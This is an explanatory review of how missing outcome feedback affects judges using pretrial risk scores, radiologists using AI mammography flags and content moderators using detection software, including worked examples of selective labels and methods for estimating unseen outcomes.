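# Missing outcome feedback in AI-assisted content moderation, criminal risk assessment and radiology

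## What moderators, judges and radiologists find out after they decide

Outcome feedback is what a person learns, after making a decision, about what happened or what was true in that case. A weather forecaster gets it by the next evening, but content moderators, judges who decide on release before trial and radiologists who read screening mammograms get much less of it. In all three jobs, software may now supply a score, a ranking or a marked region before the person decides. Without outcome feedback, people have trouble telling how reliable their own judgement and the software are. Researchers disagree about how much harm follows. Some results arrive within weeks and others after years, and in some cases there is no result to learn.

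### Judges and risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge may also set money bail. According to the article *Psychological AI*, this often means jail for people too poor to pay. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) report in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that judges make such decisions millions of times a year.

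Many courts give the judge a risk score, a statistical estimate of the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which supports courts that use the tool, describes one widely used example, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses nine factors, including age at arrest, a pending charge, earlier convictions and earlier missed hearings. Each factor carries points based on how strongly it is associated with a particular outcome. Four factors produce a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, seven produce a score from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and five produce a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. A sample sheet from Fresno County, California, pairs a missed-court score of 1 with a "success rate" of 89%. Each locality writes its own table to match scores to release conditions.

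The judge also has material that the score leaves out. APPR lists the strength of the evidence, family ties, housing, mental health, the lawyers' arguments and the victims' views, and the final decision belongs to the judge. What anyone can learn afterwards depends on that decision:

| Decision | Right in hindsight | Wrong in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | The defendant would have missed court or faced a new arrest. Nobody ever sees this. | The defendant would have come to court without a new arrest. Nobody ever sees this. |
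| Released | The defendant attends and has no new arrest. Court records show it by the end of the case. | The defendant misses a hearing or is rearrested. Records show it before trial; the judge who ordered release may not hear of it. |

Many cases fall in the top row. In Pierce County, Washington, APPR counted 36% of a sample of people booked into jail as detained. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) started from 758,027 cases with a release decision between 2008 and 2013. Its data contain missed hearings and new arrests only for defendants whom a judge released.

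The court may also record an outcome without the judge learning of it. New York judges sit by courtroom and shift, so a different judge may preside when the defendant fails to appear. Judges do learn of some failures, such as a new arrest, but a successful release produces no comparable event. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) traced what happened after judges in a large mid-Atlantic city heard a case in which police had arrested someone for a serious violent offence during pretrial release.

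A single bad outcome is weak evidence of a bad decision, and it takes many cases to tell poor judgement from bad luck. If the 89% appearance rate on the Fresno sheet is accurate, a judge who releases 100 people with that score should expect about 11 to miss court, even if every release was sensible.

### Radiologists and AI flags

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms. Tavakoli Taba, Hossain and colleagues (2017), in *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, describe the routine in Australia's national programme. Two radiologists read the images without knowing each other's verdict, and a third settles any disagreement. If the verdict is positive, the programme recalls the woman for further imaging and perhaps a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample. Otherwise she returns to routine screening.

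According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, software can be used in this routine to sort examinations by risk or to highlight suspicious findings. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, includes an example of a tumour outlined on the image with a suspicion score. The Swedish MASAI trial combined both uses. Two readers assessed each high-risk examination and one reader assessed each of the others, all with the software's decision support, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, researchers did not show the radiologists the AI result and sent high-scoring examinations to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected them.

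| Decision | Right in hindsight | Wrong in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | Biopsy confirms cancer. The assessment team knows within weeks, and the reader can look it up. | Further imaging or biopsy finds no cancer. The assessment team knows within weeks. |
| Not recalled | The woman has no cancer. No test confirms it; years without a diagnosis are the only sign. | A cancer surfaces months or years later, perhaps at another clinic, or at the next screening. |

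Radiologists find out fairly soon whether a woman they recalled has cancer, and most recalled women do not. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim results for the AI-supported half of the MASAI trial, with a recall rate of 2.2% and 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women screened. About 28 of every 100 recalled women therefore had cancer. The other recalls belong in the table's "wrong" column, even though a radiologist who recalls a woman with an estimated one-in-four chance of cancer has not made a mistake.

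Missed cancers take far longer to discover. The NHS invites women in England to breast screening every three years between the ages of 50 and 71. According to the NHS guidance *Breast screening*, updated in November 2024, screening finds cancer in about 9 women per 1,000, and about 3 per 1,000 later have an interval cancer, one diagnosed after a normal result and before the next scheduled screening. Reviewers who re-examine the earlier mammograms find no visible sign of cancer in about 80% of these cases, subtle signs that most readers would have missed in 13%, and signs that most readers would have caught in 7%. The last group is about one woman in every 4,800 screened. A radiologist who read 5,000 women's mammograms a year would take part in roughly one clear miss a year, and might not learn of it for three years.

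The clinic that diagnoses an interval cancer may belong to a different service from the one that read the mammogram. Under companion NHS guidance, *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour*, the diagnosing clinic must ask the woman whether she has had recent screening and send its images to the screening unit. The unit should complete a review within six months of the diagnosis. A tumour that causes no symptoms before the next scheduled screening is not an interval cancer, so this review does not cover it unless the woman had already gone through an assessment clinic.

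American rules focus even more on the cases that radiologists flag. The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires each mammography facility to follow positive results through to pathology, analyse them for each physician at least once a year and notify the physicians of their results. A facility must review old images for a missed cancer only if the case should "become known to the facility". Every facility must also compute three statistics, none of which counts missed cancers: the share of positive results that prove to be cancer, the number of cancers detected per 1,000 women and the recall rate.

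Australian radiologists told Tavakoli Taba and colleagues that they get fuller feedback: biopsy results every month, and a personal report every three months with their number of reads, recall rate, cancers found and cancers missed. The researchers interviewed 17 radiologists at one conference. The interviews show that such reports exist and that these radiologists value them, but not how complete the count of missed cancers is. The radiologists also learn from disagreements with the second reader, but these give them only a colleague's opinion, long before anyone knows whether the woman has cancer.

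### Content moderators and AI flags

A content moderator decides whether a post, image or video breaks a platform's rules. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, updated in January 2022, describes a process in which users report a post or software detects it, and automation then sends it to a reviewer with suitable language and subject knowledge. Reviewers first see posts that could lead to offline harm, or that break the rules and are spreading widely. When a post violates a rule, the reviewer labels which one, and these labels train the detection software. Meta's account describes no step at which the reviewer learns whether the decision was correct.

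Moderation is harder with video. *A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews*, a 2022 workshop paper from Google by Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, describes raters who must apply hundreds of fine-grained rules to long videos in limited time, and who often choose which parts to watch. Software marks stretches of the timeline as likely violations, and the rater accepts or rejects each mark. If a violation is in a stretch that the rater skipped and the software didn't mark, the video passes as clean.

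| Decision | Right by the platform's rules | Wrong by the platform's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | No later event confirms it. A second reviewer may agree, if one looks. | The author may appeal. Otherwise the error appears only if a quality reviewer re-examines the case. |
| Left up | No later event confirms it. | Users may report the post again, at any time. Otherwise the error appears only on re-examination. |

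To measure accuracy, Deodhar and colleagues had one expert and two ordinary raters review each test video independently, and treated the expert's labels as the truth. The experts had a record of better decisions and no fixed productivity targets, so they could watch more of each video. They are therefore good judges of whether a colleague overlooked a scene, but not necessarily of whether the scene counts as "graphic" violence, because they apply the same ambiguous definition as everyone else.

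### Hidden, late and disputed outcomes

These tables show three different gaps, and each would need its own remedy. In bail cases, the decision can hide the outcome, because a defendant in jail cannot miss court. Such data have selective labels, meaning that the outcome exists only for cases decided one way. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from small loans. If a loan officer approves an application that an AI system would have refused, the repayment record shows whether the borrower defaulted. If the officer refuses an application that the system would have approved, there is no loan and therefore no repayment record. Similarly, court records can reveal wrong releases but not wrong detentions, so a judge who studied only the recorded failures would find reasons to be stricter and hardly any to be more lenient.

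Acting on a suspicion in mammography, unlike detaining a defendant, leads to the test that settles it, so radiologists learn about false alarms quickly. Most missed cancers are eventually found, but late and sometimes at another clinic. This gap in feedback is partly administrative. A health service that links its records can send the result back to the radiologist, whereas no record system can recover what a detained defendant would have done if released.

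People can know everything about a post and still disagree on whether a hate speech rule covers it. Radiologists and judges face the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that reviewers in a Swiss programme found visible signs on the earlier mammogram in 37 of 119 interval cancers (31%), compared with about 20% in the English figures. Differences between the women may explain some of that gap, but so may differences between reviewers. The older NHS page *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* cites a national survey in which screening units varied in how they classified such cases. There is some room for dispute about the standard for bail, too. Rambachan and Ludwig allow for judges who prefer to be lenient with younger defendants,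 while Angelova and colleagues study a system whose law directs judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

### Calibration, automation bias and override

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often a person is right. The numbers below are invented, for two people who each make 100 judgements at each level of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Correct, well-calibrated person | Correct, overconfident person |
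|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| 80% | 80 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| 95% | 95 of 100 | 79 of 100 |

Nobody can fill in such a table without knowing the outcomes. A radiologist could complete it for recalls long before completing it for normal results, and a judge could never complete it for detentions. A person can also be very well calibrated without being skilled. On the English figures, someone who called every mammogram normal with 99% confidence would be right about 99% of the time but would find no cancers.

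People can misjudge a tool's accuracy as well as their own. Deodhar and colleagues set their software so that at least 40% of its marks would be correct. A rater who believed that nearly all the marks were correct would trust the tool too much, and one who dismissed them all would trust it too little. A rater could make either mistake and still judge their own ability correctly.

Excessive trust can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output, or lack of output, without enough checking. A rater might approve a mark without watching the scene, or stop looking where the software has marked nothing. Deodhar and colleagues saw little sign of either. Raters accepted 35% of the marks, close to the intended precision, and 56% of the violations they submitted did not overlap with any mark. These figures don't show whether raters accepted the correct marks, because a rater who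 picked 35% of them at random would have the same acceptance rate.

An override is a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, and what people can learn from it depends on its direction. If a judge releases a defendant whom the tool recommended detaining, the outcome is recorded, but if the judge detains someone whom the tool recommended releasing, no one can observe what that person would have done if released. A radiologist who recalls a woman whom the AI did not flag learns within weeks whether she has cancer, but one who dismisses a flag may wait years to find out.

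Such dismissals could matter. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, an AI model gave its top score to 44.5% of the screening examinations of women who later had an interval cancer. That percentage alone does not justify recalling every woman with a top score, because it doesn't show how many of them stayed healthy.

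There are three main views on the effects of missing outcomes. The first is that they cause lasting error, because people gain confidence from experience without gaining accuracy. The second is that analysts can use cases with known outcomes to estimate the missing ones well enough to find and correct mistakes. The third is that other causes, above all incentives and disputed standards, matter more than missing outcomes.

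## The view that experience without outcomes breeds confidence, not accuracy

Judges, radiologists and moderators learn the outcomes of only some of their decisions. According to the view that missing outcomes cause lasting error, the outcomes they do see can mislead them about their own skill, so that years on the job add confidence without adding accuracy. Psychologists call unfounded confidence in one's own predictions the illusion of validity. In *Confidence in Judgment*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) offered an influential explanation of how this illusion persists even when people learn from real results. Research at the time had found that predictions in clinical settings often had little validity and sometimes none, yet people kept their faith in their own judgement.

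### What a success rate depends on

Einhorn and Hogarth considered decisions in which a person accepts some cases, rejects others and later sees outcomes only for the accepted ones. In a bail court, release counts as acceptance. The success rate the judge sees depends on the base rate of good outcomes, the share of defendants released, the judge's skill in telling good risks from bad ones, and any treatment after release, such as a text reminder of the hearing.

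Suppose that 850 of 1,000 defendants would come to court if released. A judge with no skill detains 300 of them at random. Of the 700 released, 595 appear, which is 85%. Another 255 of those detained would also have appeared, but the judge never sees this. The judge sees nearly six successes for every failure, only because most defendants would appear if released.

A simple equation shows what is missing:

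base rate = (share released × success rate of the released) + (share detained × success rate the detained would have had)

For this judge, 0.85 = (0.7 × 0.85) + (0.3 × 0.85). The gap between the two success rates measures the judge's skill, and here it is zero. Einhorn and Hogarth expressed skill as a correlation between judgement and outcome, but the gap serves the same purpose in this example. The judge can count the shares released and detained and the success rate of the released, but doesn't know the base rate or the success rate of the detained. With two unknowns in one equation, the judge cannot work out the gap.

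The next table varies the other factors. The numbers are invented, and the reminders are assumed to bring in one in three of the people who would otherwise miss court.

| Judge | Released | Released and appear (recorded) | Detained but would have appeared (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 700 | 595 (85%) | 255 of 300 (85%) |
| No skill, court sends reminders | 700 | 630 (90%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
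| Some skill | 700 | 640 (91%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| Same skill, stricter | 400 | 380 (95%) | 470 of 600 (78%) |

The skilled judge's record is only one point better than that of an unskilled judge whose court sends reminders. The strictest judge has the best record, but keeps 470 people in jail who would have come to court, more than twice as many as the equally skilled judge who releases 700. A judge who used the recorded success rate to measure skill would mistake strictness for skill.

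The same reasoning gives a different result in breast screening, because recall is the decision that reveals the outcome and cancer is rare. On the English figures, a radiologist who recalled women at random would find cancer in roughly 1 of every 100, compared with about 28 of every 100 women recalled in the AI-supported half of the MASAI trial. An unskilled reader could not achieve the trial's rate, and even at that rate the record is not flattering, since most recalls are false alarms. Einhorn and Hogarth's model therefore explains false confidence best where good outcomes are common whatever the person does, as in bail, and explains it poorly for a radiologist's recalls.

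A judge who sees the 85% success rate could still avoid overconfidence by asking how many of the people in jail would have appeared if released. Einhorn and Hogarth argued that people seldom ask this kind of question, because they focus on the successes they can see and do not look for evidence that could prove them wrong. Fisher, in *Why Don't They Learn?*, applies a similar argument to managers who trust their intuition when hiring. These managers often hear nothing more about the candidates they rejected, and probably assume that each rejection was correct.

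### Filling in the missing outcomes

Fisher's managers treat a lack of feedback as confirmation. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) tested whether people learn from such assumptions as though they were facts. On their account, a person who rejects a case because a bad outcome seems likely, and then sees no outcome, remembers the case as if the expected outcome had happened. The person's later judgements draw on both observed and imagined outcomes.

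Remembering each case by its most likely outcome can hide a great deal of uncertainty. A judge might detain 300 people and think each of them 60% likely to miss court. By that estimate, 120 of them would have appeared if released, but the judge would remember all 300 as people who would have missed court.

*Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes the experiment, in which 64 people chose the imaginary companies they expected to make a profit. Each company had four characteristics, such as its number of staff, scored from 0 to 10. The outcome was a sum of the four, weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1, and half of the companies were profitable. Half of the participants had 120 training cases and saw the result every time. The others had 240 but saw the result only for companies they selected, so if they selected half, they would see about as many results as the first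 group. Everyone then judged 60 more companies without feedback.

| | Saw every result | Saw results only for selected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 | 32 |
| Training cases | 120 | 240 |
| Share selected in the final test | 52% | 33% |
| 95% confidence interval | 44–60% | 26–41% |
| Share predicted by constructivist coding | 48% | 34% |

People who had seen every result selected about the right number of companies, while those who had seen results only for their own selections chose too few. The shortfall was close to what Elwin and colleagues would expect if the second group had counted every rejected company as unprofitable.

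The experiment only partly supports the idea that missing outcomes prevent learning. Elwin and colleagues concluded that performance was not impaired, "in contrast to a commonly raised concern". Participants' performance could be unimpaired despite the low selection rate if they learned which companies were better than others and went wrong mainly in deciding how many to accept. Choosing 33 companies from 100 when 50 are profitable means missing at least 17 good ones, but also making fewer bad choices. Similarly, a judge might rank defendants sensibly and still detain too many.

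Two later papers extend the finding. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) compared several accounts of how people remember cases without feedback, and its three experiments supported the idea that people fill in the most likely outcome. *Living and Learning* (2012) used a recruitment task in which participants started with incorrect beliefs about applicants. Participants whose goal was to perform well hired fewer people, mostly of the kind they already favoured, and kept their incorrect beliefs. Those whose goal was to learn hired more people and corrected those beliefs. Participants who hired few applicants also came to think that few were suitable.

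Ghaffarzadegan simulated how such caution could develop. In the simulation, a decision-maker gives each case a score and accepts it if the score is above a threshold. Good cases score higher than bad ones on average, but their scores overlap. With full feedback, accepting a bad case raises the threshold and rejecting a good one lowers it. The threshold settled near the best value under these conditions, even after starting far below it.

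Then Ghaffarzadegan removed feedback on rejected cases and had the simulated decision-maker assume that every rejection was correct, although about 31 of every 100 cases rejected at the best threshold in this set-up would have been good. Each bad acceptance still raised the threshold, but nothing lowered it, so the share of cases accepted fell below the share that were good. When the decision-maker instead assumed that every rejection was wrong, it accepted too many cases.

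Many combinations of skill, confidence and speed of adjustment reproduced the experiment's 33% selection rate, but all of them required the simulated decision-maker to underestimate how many good cases it had rejected. Ghaffarzadegan describes this as overconfidence, but he inferred the simulation's confidence setting from how many companies people chose. A direct test would be to ask people how sure they were about each rejection and compare their answers with the true results.

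### Stopping after a bad experience

People can also develop lasting errors without imagining any outcomes. Denrell and March (2001) describe this as the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will not sit on a cold one either. The cat's mistake lasts because the cat avoids the experience that would correct it.

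Suppose 100 judges each release five defendants with an unfamiliar type of charge, and 15% of such defendants miss court. By chance, about 16 judges will see two or more of the five fail to appear, a failure rate of at least 40%. If those judges then detain everyone with that charge, they will never learn that the true rate is 15%. About 44 judges will see no failures and may think such defendants always appear. But they will keep releasing them, and after a few dozen more cases they will learn that some do not. The remaining errors will therefore mostly be overestimates of the risk, even though the first five cases were a fair sample and no judge misremembered anything.

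The hot stove effect is hard to fix by improving people's reasoning, because people can interpret every result correctly and still stop collecting results too soon. In Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, the bias persists even when a learner only chooses the disliked option less often instead of avoiding it completely. Most learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability also end up underestimating an option's value. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) treats the effect as the best-known case of a lasting bias in repeated choices.

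A judge who stops releasing a type of defendant no longer sees how such defendants behave after release, whereas a radiologist who stops recalling women with a certain faint pattern on their mammograms may still get at least some slow, weak feedback. The radiologist may hear about some of these women because a cancer with that pattern can be diagnosed later.

The size of the effect also depends on how much a person relies on their own cases. A court or screening service that pooled results from all its staff would have a much larger sample, so one person's bad run would have little influence. A bad run can more easily mislead a moderator or judge who hears only about their own failures.

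### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Feedback can mislead even when it is complete. Hogarth distinguished between "kind" learning environments, in which feedback accurately reflects the quality of a judgement, and "wicked" ones, in which it is missing or misleading. One of his examples, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), is a physician in an early twentieth-century hospital who was admired for spotting typhoid before patients had clear symptoms. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between examinations. Many of the people he diagnosed did develop typhoid because he had infected them, so he seemed skilled even though every outcome was visible.

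The physician's error is an extreme form of the treatment effect in Einhorn and Hogarth's model, in which something that follows the decision changes the result. In content moderation, software trained on reviewers' labels, as Meta's is, could create a milder version. If reviewers share a mistaken reading of a rule, the software could learn it and label later posts the same way. Reviewers might then take the matching labels as confirmation, although these would only reflect their own earlier decisions.

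Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked learning environments applies to types of outcome within a profession as well as to whole professions. Breast screening is a fairly kind environment for radiologists to learn how many recalls were false alarms, but much less so for learning which cancers they missed. A judge's records of released defendants are accurate about those defendants, but become misleading when the judge uses them to draw conclusions about everyone who came before the court.

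### Weather forecasters and the conditions for good intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders whose intuition served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain stable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is not a good guide to whether the expert is right.

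Weather forecasters come close to meeting both conditions. They study recurring patterns, and within a day or so they learn whether it rained. Their forecasts don't change the weather, and they learn the outcome whether they predicted rain or not, so nothing is missing in terms of the bail equation. In *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous compares forecasts of rain with physicians' diagnoses of pneumonia. The forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated, whereas the physicians were much too sure that patients had pneumonia. Plous adds that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who also get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence.

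These comparisons fit the view that outcome feedback matters, but the groups differ in other ways. Forecasters state probabilities as part of their daily work, and a physician may prefer to overstate the chance of a dangerous disease because missing it could be fatal. Unlike trials that give feedback to some people and withhold it from others, these comparisons cannot separate the effect of feedback from such differences.

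Tumours leave visible signs on many mammograms, so a radiologist who learned about every missed cancer could study the signs they had overlooked. Kahneman says in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that radiologists learn little about the accuracy of their diagnoses, whereas anaesthetists see the effects of their actions quickly. His claim about radiologists is fair for missed cancers but too strong for recalls in screening.

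Judges have weaker cues to work with. A defendant may miss court because of a work shift or a sick child weeks later, which nobody at the bail hearing can foresee. Complete outcomes would help judges state the right level of confidence, but might do little to help them identify who will miss court, because that also requires cues that predict it.

Kahneman's own experience counts against the view that missing outcomes are the main cause of overconfidence, because he stayed confident despite receiving outcome feedback. Clean Language's *The illusion of validity* recounts that he once belonged to a team that assessed would-be officers for the Israeli army. The team received regular feedback on how the soldiers later performed at the officer school, which showed that it could barely predict their performance. Kahneman recalled that he and his colleagues still felt sure about each new candidate.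 They knew that their predictions were generally poor, but each candidate made such a clear impression that this knowledge had little effect on their confidence.

Extra detail may also raise confidence without improving accuracy. Plous describes a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp in which 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists and the rest students, read a man's case history in four parts and answered the same multiple-choice questions after each part. At first they got 26% right and were 33% confident on average. Their confidence rose as they read more, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident. The psychologists did not differ significantly from the students. A long case file might likewise make a judge more confident but no more accurate, whether or not the judge later learns how the case turned out.

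### Overconfidence, excess caution or both

Missing outcomes can make a person too strict or too lenient, depending on how that person treats cases without a result. The skilled judge in the earlier table, for example, released 700 defendants and saw 640 of them (91%) appear, while the true base rate of appearance is 85%.

| What the judge assumes about the 300 detained | Implied share of all defendants who would appear | Likely error |
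|---|---|---|
| They resemble the people released | 640 of 700 (91%) | Too lenient |
| All would have missed court | 640 of 1,000 (64%) | Too strict |

People make both assumptions. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), some participants corrected fully for information the experiment had left out. Many ignored it and stated exactly the beliefs that the visible information alone would support, as in the first row. The participants in Elwin and colleagues' experiment behaved more as the second row describes, plausibly because they had rejected the missing companies themselves and so had an expectation to fill in. Enke was interested in gaps that other people create, such as events that news media do not report, which a reader may never think about.

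By this reasoning, judges would tend to be too strict about the people they detain, since they make those decisions themselves. But a policymaker who looks only at the same court's records of released defendants could make the opposite mistake and think that everyone in jail is as safe as those who were released.

A judge can also be both strict and overconfident. A judge who assumes that every detention was correct will detain too many people and be too sure about each detention. The same judge might have quite accurate beliefs about releases, whose outcomes are on record. Asking whether judges are overconfident in general would miss this difference.

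Getting no feedback at all seems to make people underconfident. *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* reports experiments in which people consistently underestimated how well they did on tasks without feedback, both when they rated their own ability and when they chose between tasks, although they performed no worse than on tasks with feedback. This counts against the idea that a lack of feedback makes people confident, at least over the short span of an experiment. In Einhorn and Hogarth's model, false confidence comes from regularly seeing successes, which moderators mostly don't. A moderator who hears nothing except when an author wins an appeal could become less confident than their error rate justifies.

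Even the general claim that people are overconfident is disputed. Plous reports that overconfidence is greatest when people do little better than chance, and that people who are right more than 80% of the time often become underconfident. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to statistical effects that can produce this pattern. For example, a person who gets every answer right cannot be overconfident on a scale that stops at 100%, but can be underconfident. They also accuse believers in a general overconfidence bias of attending selectively to the data. If they are right, overconfidence on difficult quiz questions is weak evidence of overconfidence in a judge whose released defendants nearly always come to court.

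The clearest prediction is that decision-makers who learn mainly from failures they can see, and assume their other decisions were right, will come to avoid whichever action reveals failures. Judges would release fewer people, and radiologists would recall fewer women. This effect weakens when people expect some failures and do not treat each one as a mistake, as a radiologist might with false alarms. It also weakens when they accept borderline cases to learn from them, as the participants in *Living and Learning* did when learning was the goal. In the model in Meyer and Zwiebel's *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (2007), a run of acceptances gives the decision-maker increasingly precise information, and a rejection wipes it out. Past acceptances can therefore have two opposing effects on later ones, so a judge's history of releases could encourage more releases or fewer, even if the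 judge reasons well.

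## The view that missing outcomes can be estimated from the cases that are seen

A judge cannot work out the true base rate from personal records alone, because the equation for it has two unknowns. A court can compare the records of many judges, who differ in strictness and are often assigned cases by rota. If a strict judge detains a certain kind of defendant and a lenient colleague releases the same kind, the lenient judge's records show how such defendants behave after release. People who treat missing outcomes as a measurement problem argue that institutions can use these differences in strictness to estimate how often their staff are wrong, even though nobody learns what a particular detained defendant would have done.

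### What one judge's records can rule out

Here, a released defendant fails by missing court or being rearrested. The overall failure rate is the share of all defendants who would fail if the court released everyone. Like the base rate of appearance, it is the sum of two parts, one for released defendants and one for detained defendants.

Suppose judge A hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 people, of whom 135 fail. Those 135 are 13.5% of all cases. The number of the 100 detained defendants who would have failed if released is unknown, but the overall failure rate must be between 13.5%, if none would have, and 23.5%, if all would have.

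The distance between these bounds equals the share of defendants detained, so hearing more cases would not shrink it. Judge B hears 1,000 comparable cases and releases 700 people, of whom 84 fail. Based on B's records alone, the failure rate if all 1,000 were released could be anywhere from 8.4% to 38.4%. In the New York City data used in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), judges released 72% of defendants, and 30% of those released missed court or were rearrested, which gives bounds of about 22% and 50%.

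### Contraction

A court that only wants to know whether an algorithm would choose better than its judges may not need the overall rate. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a method for this comparison, called contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It starts from the most lenient judge, whose records contain the most outcomes:

1. Take the 900 people whom A released. All their outcomes are known.
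2. Have the algorithm rank them by risk and detain the 200 riskiest on paper. This leaves 700, as many as B released.
3. Count the failures among the 700. Suppose there are 63.
4. Compare this with B's 84.

The algorithm has a quarter fewer failures than B for the same number of releases. B also does better than chance, since randomly detaining 200 of the 900 people A released would have left about 105 failures. With only 1,000 cases each, a difference of 21 or more failures would occur by luck about 7 times in 100 even if the algorithm and B were equally good, so a court would want more data before acting on the difference.

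Contraction counts only observed outcomes, so nobody has to guess one. Judge A may have noticed something no file records, such as a defendant's mother coming to the hearing, but every failure in the count happened. The method requires comparable caseloads and a judge more lenient than the policy under test. Judge A's records cannot be used to estimate what would happen if the court released 95% of defendants, because A released a smaller share.

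The result also describes the algorithm working on top of A's decisions, because A had already detained 100 people. Suppose the algorithm acting alone would release 40 of those 100 and 660 of A's other defendants, and that 57 of the 660 fail. The outcomes for the 40 are unknown, so the total number of failures could be anything from 57 to 97, which might be better or worse than B's 84. D'Amour shows that this uncertainty depends on the share of cases in which the human detained someone and the algorithm would not have, here 40 in 1,000. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction a heuristic but note that researchers have used it to show algorithms outperforming some judges.

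### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Arnold and colleagues estimate the overall failure rate. They reason that if a judge received cases at random and released nearly everyone, the failure rate among the people she released would be almost the same as the overall rate. New York has no such judge, but some of its judges release 85% of defendants or more. The researchers therefore fit a curve relating each judge's release rate to the failure rate among the people that judge released, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

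Judge A releases 90% of defendants, and 15% of those released fail. Judge B releases 70%, and 12% of those released fail. A straight line through these two points gives a failure rate of 16.5% if every defendant were released. By this estimate, 165 of every 1,000 defendants would fail, including 30 of the 100 whom A detains. The other 70 would come to court without a new arrest.

Once the overall failure rate is estimated, the only unknown in each judge's equation is the failure rate among the defendants that judge detained. Solving for it lets the court compare judges' skill without confusing it with strictness. Of B's 300 detained defendants, 81 (27%) would have failed, which is 15 points above the rate among those B released. The difference for A is also 15 points, but with only two judges, fitting a straight line makes the differences equal. With many judges, one whose released defendants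 fail less often than the curve predicts is probably choosing more carefully than colleagues with similar release rates.

Arnold and colleagues rely on three assumptions. The rota must assign judges effectively at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place. Judges must affect failures only by releasing or detaining people, and not, for example, by giving some defendants a sterner warning. Finally, the curve must keep its shape beyond the most lenient judges. The researchers got similar results from several ways of extending the curve, but the extension is the part that matters most, and there are no records to check it against.

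Differences in skill between judges can make the estimate wrong. Suppose the true overall failure rate is 16.5%, judge B releases people at random and judge A chooses carefully. B's released defendants then fail at 16.5% and A's at 15%, and a line through these points falls to about 14.3% at a release rate of 100%, which is too low. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which judges deciding whether people were negligent differ in both skill and strictness. The strictest judge holds 59% of people liable but wrongly does so to only 5% of the careful ones, while the most lenient holds 51% liable and wrongly does so to 45% of the careful ones. Some methods assume that a strict judge would punish anyone a lenient judge punishes, which would not hold here. Arnold and colleagues do not need this assumption, but they do need the judges' averages to follow a curve that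 they can extend.

Chen and colleagues study a formula that compares two judges and estimates the overall failure rate by dividing the extra failures by the extra releases. Judge A released 200 more people than Judge B and had 51 more failures, so the formula gives 25.5%. This is impossibly high, because the rate can be at most 23.5% given A's records. The formula is exact only if differences in leniency are unrelated to defendants' unrecorded risk, but A and B evidently differ most over the riskier defendants, as competent judges would. Chen and colleagues describe the conditions for an exact answer as overly strong, and they derive bounds for cases where those conditions fail.

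| Method | Result for judges A and B | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds from A's records | Overall rate between 13.5% and 23.5% | None about the people A detained |
| Straight-line extrapolation | Overall rate of 16.5% | The rota works like a lottery, and the line continues past 90% |
| Extra failures divided by extra releases | Overall rate of 25.5%, which A's records rule out | The rota works like a lottery, and leniency gaps are unrelated to unrecorded risk |
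| Contraction | 63 failures for the algorithm, 84 for B | Comparable caseloads, and the algorithm would also detain A's 100 |

### Randomising the advice

A court can also run an experiment that randomly varies whether the judge sees the tool's recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that this measures how much the recommendation changes the number of errors, even though nobody can count the errors in either group. In the invented example below, N is the number of people in each group who would not fail if released.

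| | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released and failed | 84 | 90 |
| Released and did not fail | 616 | 650 |
| Detained needlessly | N − 616 | N − 650 |

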